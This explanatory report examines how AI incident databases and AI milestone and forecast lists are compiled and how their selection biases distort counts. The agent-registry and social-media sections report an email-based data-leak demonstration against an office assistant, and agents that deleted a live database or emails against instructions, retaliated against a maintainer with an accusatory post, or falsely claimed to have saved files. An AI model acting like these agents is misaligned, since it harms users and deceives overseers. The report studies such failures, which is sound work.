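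If the most active submitter had taken a long break, the number of new incidents could have dropped by up to 23 percent with no change in how AI systems behaved, though the real drop would have been smaller because others would have submitted some of the same stories. One person's curiosity can also make a topic look prominent, as it did with Kosovo. Atherton told the database's blog that he was interested in mapping the reporting on ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and named six incidents about it. Three of them are numbered 255, 256 and 257, which suggests that somebody entered them together, not that the system failed three times in quick succession.

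Passive reading favours heavily covered events even when readers have no preferences. Suppose each article about an incident independently has a 5 percent chance of reaching a contributor who submits it. An incident with 40 articles then has an 87 percent chance of reaching the editors, while one with two articles has about a 10 percent chance, even if it did more harm.

Editorial review cannot correct much of this, partly because editors only see what is submitted and partly because the editors and the main submitters overlap. Atherton, Lam and Perkins were all editors by 2023, and a year later the three accounted for 40 percent of the incidents. Half of the editors active in 2023 had earned the position by submitting many good incidents. This overlap has advantages, since people who know the rules send in complete submissions and are less likely to propose an event that is already in the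 database. But a story that does not strike this group as an AI incident faces the same intuition at submission and again at review. Atherton and McGregor seem well aware of the danger, since they warn editors about over-representing English-language and widely publicised cases and recommend searching local outlets and regulators' notices when feasible.

### Controversies and filtered news

The AIAAIC Repository also relies on people to judge each case, but its scope is wider. According to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Agarwal and Nene, still reflects this origin by requiring a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The AIID's definition does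 not require publicity, although in practice an incident must become public for the AIID to find out about it.

AIAAIC's entries for 2024 include Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, OpenAI collecting YouTube videos to train GPT-4, and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. The first two might not qualify for the AIID, whose editors cannot record an event merely because someone gathered data for AI training. Agarwal and Nene think the journal case fails the OECD's definition of an incident because it concerns authors' ethics and journals' screening. People studying public arguments about AI will find material in AIAAIC that a strict harm test would exclude. However, they cannot repeat the calculation about dominant submitters, because AIAAIC does not publish contributor details.

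The OECD's monitor, AIM, finds incidents in news articles instead of relying on submitters. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters, about 1,000 of which involve AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each AI-related cluster and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Next, the models classify the individual articles, and the cluster takes the most common label, so a cluster first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm.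 The system also compares each new event with existing ones to catch duplicates, but articles that appear after a four-day window are likely to become separate entries.

The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards its monitor adds each day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's growth suggests the higher figure is closer. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in spring 2026 and about 18,935 in November, an increase of roughly 24 a day over six months. Some of that increase may come from older events, which the OECD has been reprocessing with the newer method.

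There are so many irrelevant clusters that even an accurate filter will accept a lot of them. Suppose that 15 of a day's 1,000 clusters are incidents or hazards, and that the models accept all 15 but also 1 percent of the rest. They would add about 10 false entries, so 40 percent of the day's output would be wrong. The true error rate may be lower or higher, but Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM does pick up composite narratives, articles explaining a pattern, and accounts of possible vulnerabilities.

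AIM gains breadth because a story in a provincial paper can get in without a volunteer reading it, provided that Event Registry covers the outlet and tags the story as being about AI. But AIM cannot include a lawsuit that no journalist has covered, whereas an AIID contributor could submit the court filing. The OECD is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

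### A registry of agent failures

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, cover only AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and delegated authority. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records, the press and existing incident databases. They found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record needs a source the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads without a retrievable source and excluded them from all their statistics. According to the Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident*, outsiders can contribute under the same conditions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim. It still lets readers quickly check whether the record matches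 the source.

The registry's largest addition is proofs of concept. In one record, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking anything. No customer is known to have been harmed, so the AIID would normally classify this as an "issue". Another record describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to alter anything. Kumar and colleagues label the first "demonstrated" and the second "realized".

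That label greatly affects any count. Of the 487 records, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations or from responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a weakness reports it through proper channels. Only five of those 285 involved a real consequence for a real party, compared with 179 of the 202 attacks and accidents observed in actual use. The registry therefore documents 184 harmful events caused by agents, but a reader who ignored the label could count 487.

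The written scope also excludes many things that other catalogs contain, including deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased model output, and the older kind of software that ranks applicants or decides who is eligible for a benefit. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that their records cannot support claims about automated discrimination in general.

Like the AIID, the registry depends heavily on a few suppliers. One independent security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells products for securing agents, and such a company might benefit from a long list of vulnerabilities. However, they insist on separating demonstrations from real harm, which works against that incentive, and they have prepared the records and code for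 others to inspect. The conflict is therefore a reason to check what they chose to include rather than to ignore the registry.

### Searching social media

Annoyed users post screenshots of many agent failures that never reach a journalist or a security advisory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for such posts. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction or lying to the user. A post had to mention AI, include a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The table follows the posts from October 2025 to March 2026.

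| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents after merging posts about the same event | 698 | 78% |

For the quick screening, Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to keep anything borderline. For the scoring, they took the opposite approach, telling a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to choose the lower of two scores and assume an ordinary error when unsure. They also removed anything that appeared to come from an experiment.

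The number of incidents depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the score for posts whose evidence is clear but incomplete, of minor importance or somewhat doubtful. If the researchers had required at least a 6, they would have reported 182 incidents. They checked the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also rated, and the model agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. This supports the model's scoring, but it does not establish that 5 is the right cut-off, and it cannot show whether a convincing screenshot is fake.

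In the one incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. More typical cases include an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, and one that claimed to have saved files it had not saved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of what they found.

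The AIID's rules account for part of that gap, because many of the incidents caused little harm. But losing hundreds of emails would arguably pass the five questions, and AIID editors can accept a first-hand post when no better source exists. Such cases are missing mainly because contributors read the news, which seldom covers them. The search on X also misses incidents, such as those that people complain about on Reddit and agents' mistakes that companies keep confidential.

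The table shows roughly what would result from applying each of the five collections' published rules to the same events. It assumes that someone submits each event to every collection that accepts submissions.

| Event | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM | Agent Incident Registry | *Scheming in the wild* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers make an office assistant leak data in a demonstration | As an issue | Perhaps | As a hazard, if in the news | Yes, as demonstrated | No |
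| A firm trains a model on videos without permission | No | Yes | Perhaps, if in the news | No | No |
| An agent deletes a user's files against instructions, and only a post on X mentions it | Yes, if the evidence holds up | Perhaps | No | Yes, with a usable quotation | Yes |
| Older scoring software wrongly refuses benefits, according to a court filing that no journalist covered | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No |
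| A fake video of a candidate circulates and makes the news | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the five events would appear in every collection, so readers cannot simply add or rank the lists' totals. The lists also draw on one another. AIAAIC submitted 25 AIID incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene's figures, and Kumar and colleagues used existing incident databases as one of their sources. An event recorded in one catalog is therefore more likely to be recorded in another.

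## How AI milestones and timeline predictions are collected

AI milestones usually get listed because the people who built or used the system announced them. The list's maintainer then has to decide how much of the result counts, which date to give it, and whether to mention failed attempts. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol raised few of these questions because the match had rules and a date, and it was public, so DeepMind could not have hidden a defeat.

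Choosing the milestones in advance also keeps the unachieved ones in the record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* classifies AI experts' forecasts for a list of tasks as early, on time or late. The experts had dated six tasks too early and six too late. A list compiled from announcements could not have produced that result, because it would have left out the tasks that AI had not yet managed. Somebody still has to judge when a task is done. For example, one task is playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which a program could arguably do without entering the tournament.

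### Problems marked "open"

In mathematics, the best-known milestone list is the website Erdős Problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered money for solutions to some of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the English mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In early 2023 he put a couple of hundred online, mainly for his own use. The site listed 1,221 problems by October 2026.

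Bloom aims to list all the interesting Erdős problems rather than every one, a standard he calls personal and subjective in the site's FAQ. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered a prize for it. Other problems usually have to make sense on their own, which rules out a remark at the end of a technical lemma asking whether the bound can be improved. Bloom also rewrites statements he finds unclear, so the version an AI system solves may be his wording of what Erdős meant.

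Erdős Problems gives each problem a status. According to a disclaimer on the site, "open" means that its owner, Bloom, currently believes the problem is unsolved, but papers he does not know of may already contain a solution. This convention is sensible for a site that helps people decide what to work on, since the worst outcome is that somebody spends an afternoon searching the literature, but it is a poor test of whether an AI system has done something new.

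In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reproduces the post, which Weil later deleted, and Bloom's reply. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references he had not known about that solved the problems. An earlier post by Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck had caused the same confusion. Marcus points out in *Erdosgate* that readers took "found a solution" to mean that the model had worked one out.

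Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, says the model scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. This slightly understates the result, because a specialist who had spent more than two years on the list had missed those papers, and finding them improved the site. Still, the milestone was in literature search, not in mathematics as Weil had announced.

People who knew about the episode made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself before any human had. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time he had made this mistake, and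 asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

Wrong "open" labels are rare across the list but common among the problems that AI appears to solve. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that the site marked as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. The search thus found wrong labels on only 1.3 percent of the 700 problems, but on 69 percent of the 13 for which Gemini produced an answer. Problems with forgotten solutions are overrepresented among apparent AI successes because they are often easier than the rest and the solution may have been in the model's training data.

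### What counts as solved

Barreto and Price had better luck with Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. They had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who was active on the site, called it a milestone, with qualifications. He wrote that the AI had worked "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt, and had solved the problem in the spirit intended, as the site's community reconstructed it. He added that the result was new to the best of the community's knowledge, although similar results had been proved by similar methods.

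A list with one line per milestone has no room for these qualifications, and it also has to assign credit. Barreto and Price chose the problem and had learned to get further by misleading the model about how hard a problem was. A second AI tool, Aristotle, checked the proof, and another forum member had ChatGPT write up the result. AI did most of the intellectual work, but "solved by AI" would overstate its role.

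The same difficulty is easier to count in results on whole batches of problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so the proofs are correct. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem, and that the nine resolved statements belong to seven problems.

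| Problem | What the agent settled | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The problem as posed | Solved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved; this is a stronger result | Solved |
| 741 | Two of the possible readings of the word "density" | Marked solved, though a third reading of one part remains open |
| 12 | Two of its three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

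The same work can therefore be counted correctly as nine statements, seven problems, five problems marked solved, or four problems solved unambiguously. The success rate of nine out of 353, or 2.5 percent, is for statements, so dividing the four clear solutions by 353 would mix problems with statements.

Even the number of open problems depends on which labels count as open. The database behind the site uses labels such as "verifiable" and "falsifiable" for problems that a finite computation might settle. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Huschenbeth (2026) asked other volunteers which of these to count as open when measuring their progress in translating the open problems into Lean. The website colours both labels red, like ordinary open problems.

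### Which date to use

The date a problem's status changes is often a poor guide to when it was solved. A chart of status changes would date the solution of Problem 333 to December 2025, 48 years after Erdős's paper. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that some of those solutions were also years old.

Delays can work in the other direction too. The site had 565 solved problems in early August 2026. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) charts a database snapshot from 17 October with 576 resolved, only 11 more. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks 68 especially hard conjectures from the site, counted 17 of those alone as solved between August and 29 October. Some may have been solved after 17 October, but a large release of proofs by OpenAI on 6 October settled many of them, so the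 database was probably out of date.

Willems warns that the dates show when the database was updated, and that the AI release dates on the same chart do not show which model, if any, helped with a problem. The share of problems resolved rose from 35.5 percent in the first snapshot to 47.2 percent in October. This share can change without any new mathematics, because it falls whenever Bloom adds an unsolved problem and rises whenever somebody finds an old paper that solved a listed problem.

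An announcement date is also weak evidence of when AI systems first became able to solve a problem, because someone has to try the problem first. Bloom added a comment section to the site in August 2025, which drew a community of hobbyists and students, and by early 2026 the large AI companies had noticed that his list could serve as a test. The number of attempts must have risen enormously, so the growing count of solved problems reflects more attempts as well as better models.

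### Attempts that nobody announces

Tao started a community wiki page to track AI contributions to the problems. In a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, he described the main weakness of such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also said that the cost is often undisclosed, the amount of human guidance is unclear, and solutions may draw heavily on earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems.

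OpenAI gave the number of attempts in one of its 2026 announcements but not in another. On 1 August, the company published ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each of which cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

The October release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports, and OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats each group as one problem. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. It therefore made at least some progress on about 9 percent of the problems it tried and completely solved about 6 percent, roughly 234 problems. A catalog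 could record the release as 1, 234, 372 or 722 milestones.

About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original question. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed such a match for the collection, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs.

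Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid these problems by fixing the list before the results came in. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open, picking those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now tracks them. Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours. Of the first five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3 percent) and the others solved none.

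The 3 percent is what one model achieved on a fixed budget, while the figure of 17 solved by late October counts solutions by anyone using any means, including OpenAI with a model and budget of its own choosing. Epoch AI keeps its official test runs, its own less systematic attempts and outside solutions in separate groups, so readers can use the figure that fits their question.

| List | Who chose the problems | What counts | Where failures appear |
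|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problems | Bloom, adding more over time | Any solution, old or new, by people or machines | The problem stays open, whether or not anybody tried |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Volunteers who had translated statements into Lean | A Lean proof of a statement | In the total of 353 |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | Full solutions and partial ones | In the total of about 4,000 |
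| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, before any testing | A Lean proof or disproof | In the total of 68 |

Bloom has long objected to using his whole site as a measure of AI progress, because the problems vary widely in difficulty and in how hard people had tried to solve them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the site revived them, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. He estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre of the 68. Seventeen more solutions in under three months are much stronger evidence of rapid progress than the site's total, although Epoch AI's count includes solutions by people.

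Some of the 68 conjectures on the short list are closely related. Seven concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Erdős and Bloom, and one new idea might conceivably settle all seven. Three others ask how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is listed as a separate conjecture, so proving any one of them would settle all three.

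The volunteers who made the site reliable have less reason to stay. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them, and Tao has stepped away from the community to focus on his work. Bloom complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Problems can now be added to the list of claimed solutions faster than anyone can decide whether they belong there.

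### Ninety-five predictions and one date each

Collections of timeline predictions record what people said would happen, so no one can inflate an entry by overstating what a machine did. Their compilers must instead turn loose statements into comparable dates. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned the best-known early collection from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who searched the literature for predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

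Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, the stated year if someone gave it a 50 percent chance, and the median answer for a group of experts. He left dates for partial AI and for AI far beyond human level unchanged because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he read the source and decided whether the writer meant a range or an end date.

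These decisions can matter a great deal. A person who writes that AI will arrive "in about 100 years" and one who writes "within about 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but taking the midpoint of the second statement puts their predictions 50 years apart. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives this example and uses another method. For each statement, it records the earliest year by which the person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which they implied that it was less likely than not. This method also has a drawback, because it records someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting the year 3000.

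AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results listed as one person's view, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. It added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. Under AI Impacts' own reading, the median year by which AI became more likely than not was 2037, and the mean was 2067. Such means are nearly useless because a few distant dates dominate them. Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207 is in the original data and alone raises the mean of the 95 by almost two years. He no longer stood by it when he published the data.

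In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released one version of the spreadsheet with his date estimates and another without them. He invited readers to set their rules first and then make their own estimates from the second version. Comparing those estimates with his shows how much a result depends on one person's reading, which few catalogs make so easy to test.

### The column that was not about experts

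Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts predicted AI timelines no better than non-experts. They counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 (39 percent) of the non-expert predictions. Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, and both resembled a graph of 15 old predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no group of predictors stood out and that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

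Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the 2012 paper had almost certainly used a column called "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. That label applied to experts who relied on their own intuition without giving reasons, and to non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. Exactly 62 predictions had the label, and the other 33 did not.

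The comparison therefore had little to do with expertise. An AI researcher who presented a model of progress counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons each time. These repeated names made up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they do not fully explain the resemblance between the groups. Grace found about ten other classifications obviously doubtful. In a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to the false conclusion. He said the error was discovered because he and Armstrong had made the data public.

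Armstrong then produced new figures using the groups AI Impacts had assigned each person to. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) group consists of people working specifically on machines with broad human-level abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
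| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot, although some are tiny. Only nine predictions in AI Impacts' version come from "others". The table still does not show that experts forecast well, because it compares the groups' predictions with one another and not with what happened. The error invalidates the evidence that expertise makes no difference to the dates people predict.

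The finding that dates about 20 years away are popular still holds, because it did not depend on the faulty column. Adding the two original groups together gives 34 of 95 predictions in the range of 16 to 25 years. This count may reflect what people believed or only what they chose to publish.

### Who volunteers a prediction

Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write a book about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests that people tend to publish views that will surprise others, and that publishers prefer developments that readers will live to see. Both very early and very late predictions can be surprising, but the publishers' preference favours only early ones.

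The way a collector searches can add to the effect. In a public bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil said yes and Mitchell Kapor said no, but the original dataset recorded a prediction only for Kurzweil. Similarly, a group of people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and omitted the others, so the wording of the question largely determined the recorded prediction. AI Impacts tried to remove such cases, but it cannot do much about writers who leave AI out of their descriptions of life in 2050 because they do not expect it by then.

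Surveys are less affected by this selection bias, since people who expect nothing soon can say so by ticking a box. AI Impacts compared the median dates in seven surveys with the median dates predicted by similar people in the dataset.

| Survey | Similar people's public statements | Survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
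| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts puts the gap between surveys and public statements at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. Both figures are defensible, because the average gap is just under ten years across the four surveys with a single figure to compare, but between five and six years if the other three are counted as showing no difference. The Kruel interviews appear in both sets of data, which should make the two sets more alike. Surveys and statements also differ in what they record. A survey usually asks for the year a person expects AI, while a public statement may mention a later year that was under discussion. That would make the statements look later than people's real expectations and hide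 part of the gap.

An older poll suggests that the difference was once much larger. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Sotala, cites a survey of 63 experts that Donald Michie carried out in 1973. Only 17 chose 20 years or less for AI at the level of a human adult, while 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. AI Impacts' dataset has six published predictions from before 1980, all for less than 30 years ahead. If those six had been picked at random from Michie's respondents, the chance that all of them would be so short is about one in 2,600. Some of the six may date from years when the whole field was more hopeful, so that figure exaggerates the case. Still, a reader who knew only the published predictions would badly misjudge what AI researchers in the 1970s believed.

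Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would not settle how optimistic a well-informed person should be. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, and even more likely to work on AGI. Among predictions in the dataset made since 2000, the median AGI researcher gave a date 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher. The two groups made 29 of those 41 predictions, so any optimism they share dominates the total. AI Impacts concludes that such collections of predictions are probably too optimistic by decades. It concedes that the groups might differ because AGI researchers know something others do not, and the dataset cannot rule that out.

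Later surveys have partly addressed selection bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether some kinds of researchers were more likely to respond. This check can detect bias in who responds, but not in who becomes an AI researcher.

Volunteers still compile lists of public predictions as well. One example is jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*. A commenter on it found the list more interesting than the one on Manifold, a prediction market, and thought the way the predictions were selected might be the reason. Interesting predictions make the list better to read, and it also lets people check whether named forecasters were right.

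## Which failures go unrecorded

People who expect no human-level AI this century seldom publish a forecast, so lists of forecasts contain few of their views. Incident databases lose cases in more ways, because several people have to pass a case along before it becomes an entry. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters at which a case can drop out. A diligent editor can still find a case lost at the fifth, capture by the database, but not one lost at the first, detection.

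### A failure for each filter

**Detection.** The patient in Incident 1695 noticed the error because a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms looks absurd in a medical record. If the scribe had instead left out an allergy she mentioned, the note would have looked normal and she could have overlooked the omission. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes is harder still to catch, because each applicant sees only their own refusal and only the lender has the totals that would show a pattern. In the version Mengesha and colleagues describe, the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the problem.

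Some cases are not recorded as AI incidents because the victims don't know that AI was involved. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. But about 62,000 of the complaints involved "pig butchering", a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Few victims can tell whether a program wrote the messages or made the face on the call. The number of cases involving AI is probably well above 4,400, but the complaints aren't enough to determine how far above.

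Seven US federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial-recognition searches up to April 2023, according to congressional auditors. State and local police carry out most such searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs. If the software picks out the wrong person and the police file mentions only "a lead", the file doesn't show that AI contributed to the wrongful arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten wrongful arrests involving facial recognition through 2024, but its list includes only cases that reached the courts or the press.

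Research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The rate for investment fraud may be higher, since the average loss per complaint was about $118,000 in 2025, and people who lose that much have more reason to report it.

Companies also tend to keep near misses private. In Verizon's latest yearly review of security incidents, about a third of the incidents in the financial sector were confirmed data breaches, but among large financial organisations the share was about 96 percent. Mengesha and colleagues think this is because large firms handle failed attacks internally and call in outsiders mainly when data has leaked.

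Some failures are fully documented in official records and still don't reach a catalog. Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Even allowing for duplicates, that two-year total is about as large as the AIID's total of 1,460 incidents of all kinds across all years. Most of the crashes damaged property without injuring anyone. Property damage counts as harm under the AIID's definition, but minor damage rarely makes the news, so contributors don't come across it.

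If an audit shows that a lender's model refuses one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same finances, Atherton and McGregor's rule on aggregate claims classifies the finding as an issue, not an incident. An audit covering thousands of applicants would therefore add no incidents to the database, although one refused applicant with a lawyer could add one.

### How the losses multiply

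Suppose two kinds of failure each happen 1,000 times a year, and each case must pass six filters to become an entry. The first kind, perhaps a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter, so about 531 cases (53 percent) become entries. The second kind, perhaps a wrongly refused benefit, has a 50 percent chance at each filter, so about 16 cases (1.6 percent) become entries. The first kind will appear about 34 times as often as the second, although they are equally common and their pass rates at each filter differ by less than a factor of two.

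Improving a single filter doesn't help much. If courts made benefit disputes easy to search and the capture rate for wrongly refused benefits rose from 50 to 90 percent, the catalog would gain 28 entries a year instead of 16.

Multiplying the pass rates gives an exact result only if each rate is measured among the cases that passed the earlier filters. Suppose half of the people refused a benefit have a lawyer and their cases pass every filter, while the other half's cases pass none. Each filter alone would let through half of all cases, and 50 percent would end up in the database, whereas multiplying those rates would give 1.6 percent. Real failures probably lie between these extremes, because a case dramatic enough to pass one filter is likely to pass the next. Mengesha and colleagues are right that the biases compound, but the factor of 34 illustrates how large the effect can get and is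 not an estimate for any actual catalog.

### Countries and languages

To measure how many failures a catalog misses, researchers need an outside count to compare it with. They have one for vehicle crashes, and the search of X for scheming agents provided another by finding hundreds of incidents, most of which were missing from the AIID. For countries, companies and types of victim, researchers have mainly counted what the catalogs contain. Those counts can show that a catalog is lopsided, but not how much of the imbalance comes from selection and how much from real differences in how often failures occur.

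AIAAIC's repository has a field for country. In May 2024, by Agarwal and Nene's count, its 905 incidents included these:

| Country | Incidents | Share of the repository |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% |
| China | 53 | 5.9% |
| India | 21 | 2.3% |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% |

India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so the repository had over 80 times as many incidents per American as per Indian. Part of that difference must be real, because Americans have had more AI products for longer. The country field can also refer to either where an incident originated or where it did harm. But the true rate of harm per person is unlikely to differ by anywhere near a factor of 80.

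The AIID had no country field, so Agarwal and Nene looked at its news sources instead. The Guardian led with 143 reports, followed by The Verge with 95 and the New York Times with 94. The eight most common sources were all American or British and supplied 632 reports. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 3,545 reports in the database three months later, so those eight outlets probably supplied nearly a fifth of them.

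*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 AIID incidents, describes the reports as almost exclusively in English. It also says that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents that the media cover. Both claims are plausible, but they appear in the paper's discussion of its limitations, without figures.

When the OECD monitor's software chooses articles to summarise, it ranks each outlet within its own country, so a leading Kenyan newspaper can rank as high as a leading American one. This may improve the description of an event already in the system, but it doesn't add events that no monitored outlet has covered. The OECD says the monitor probably contains only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards.

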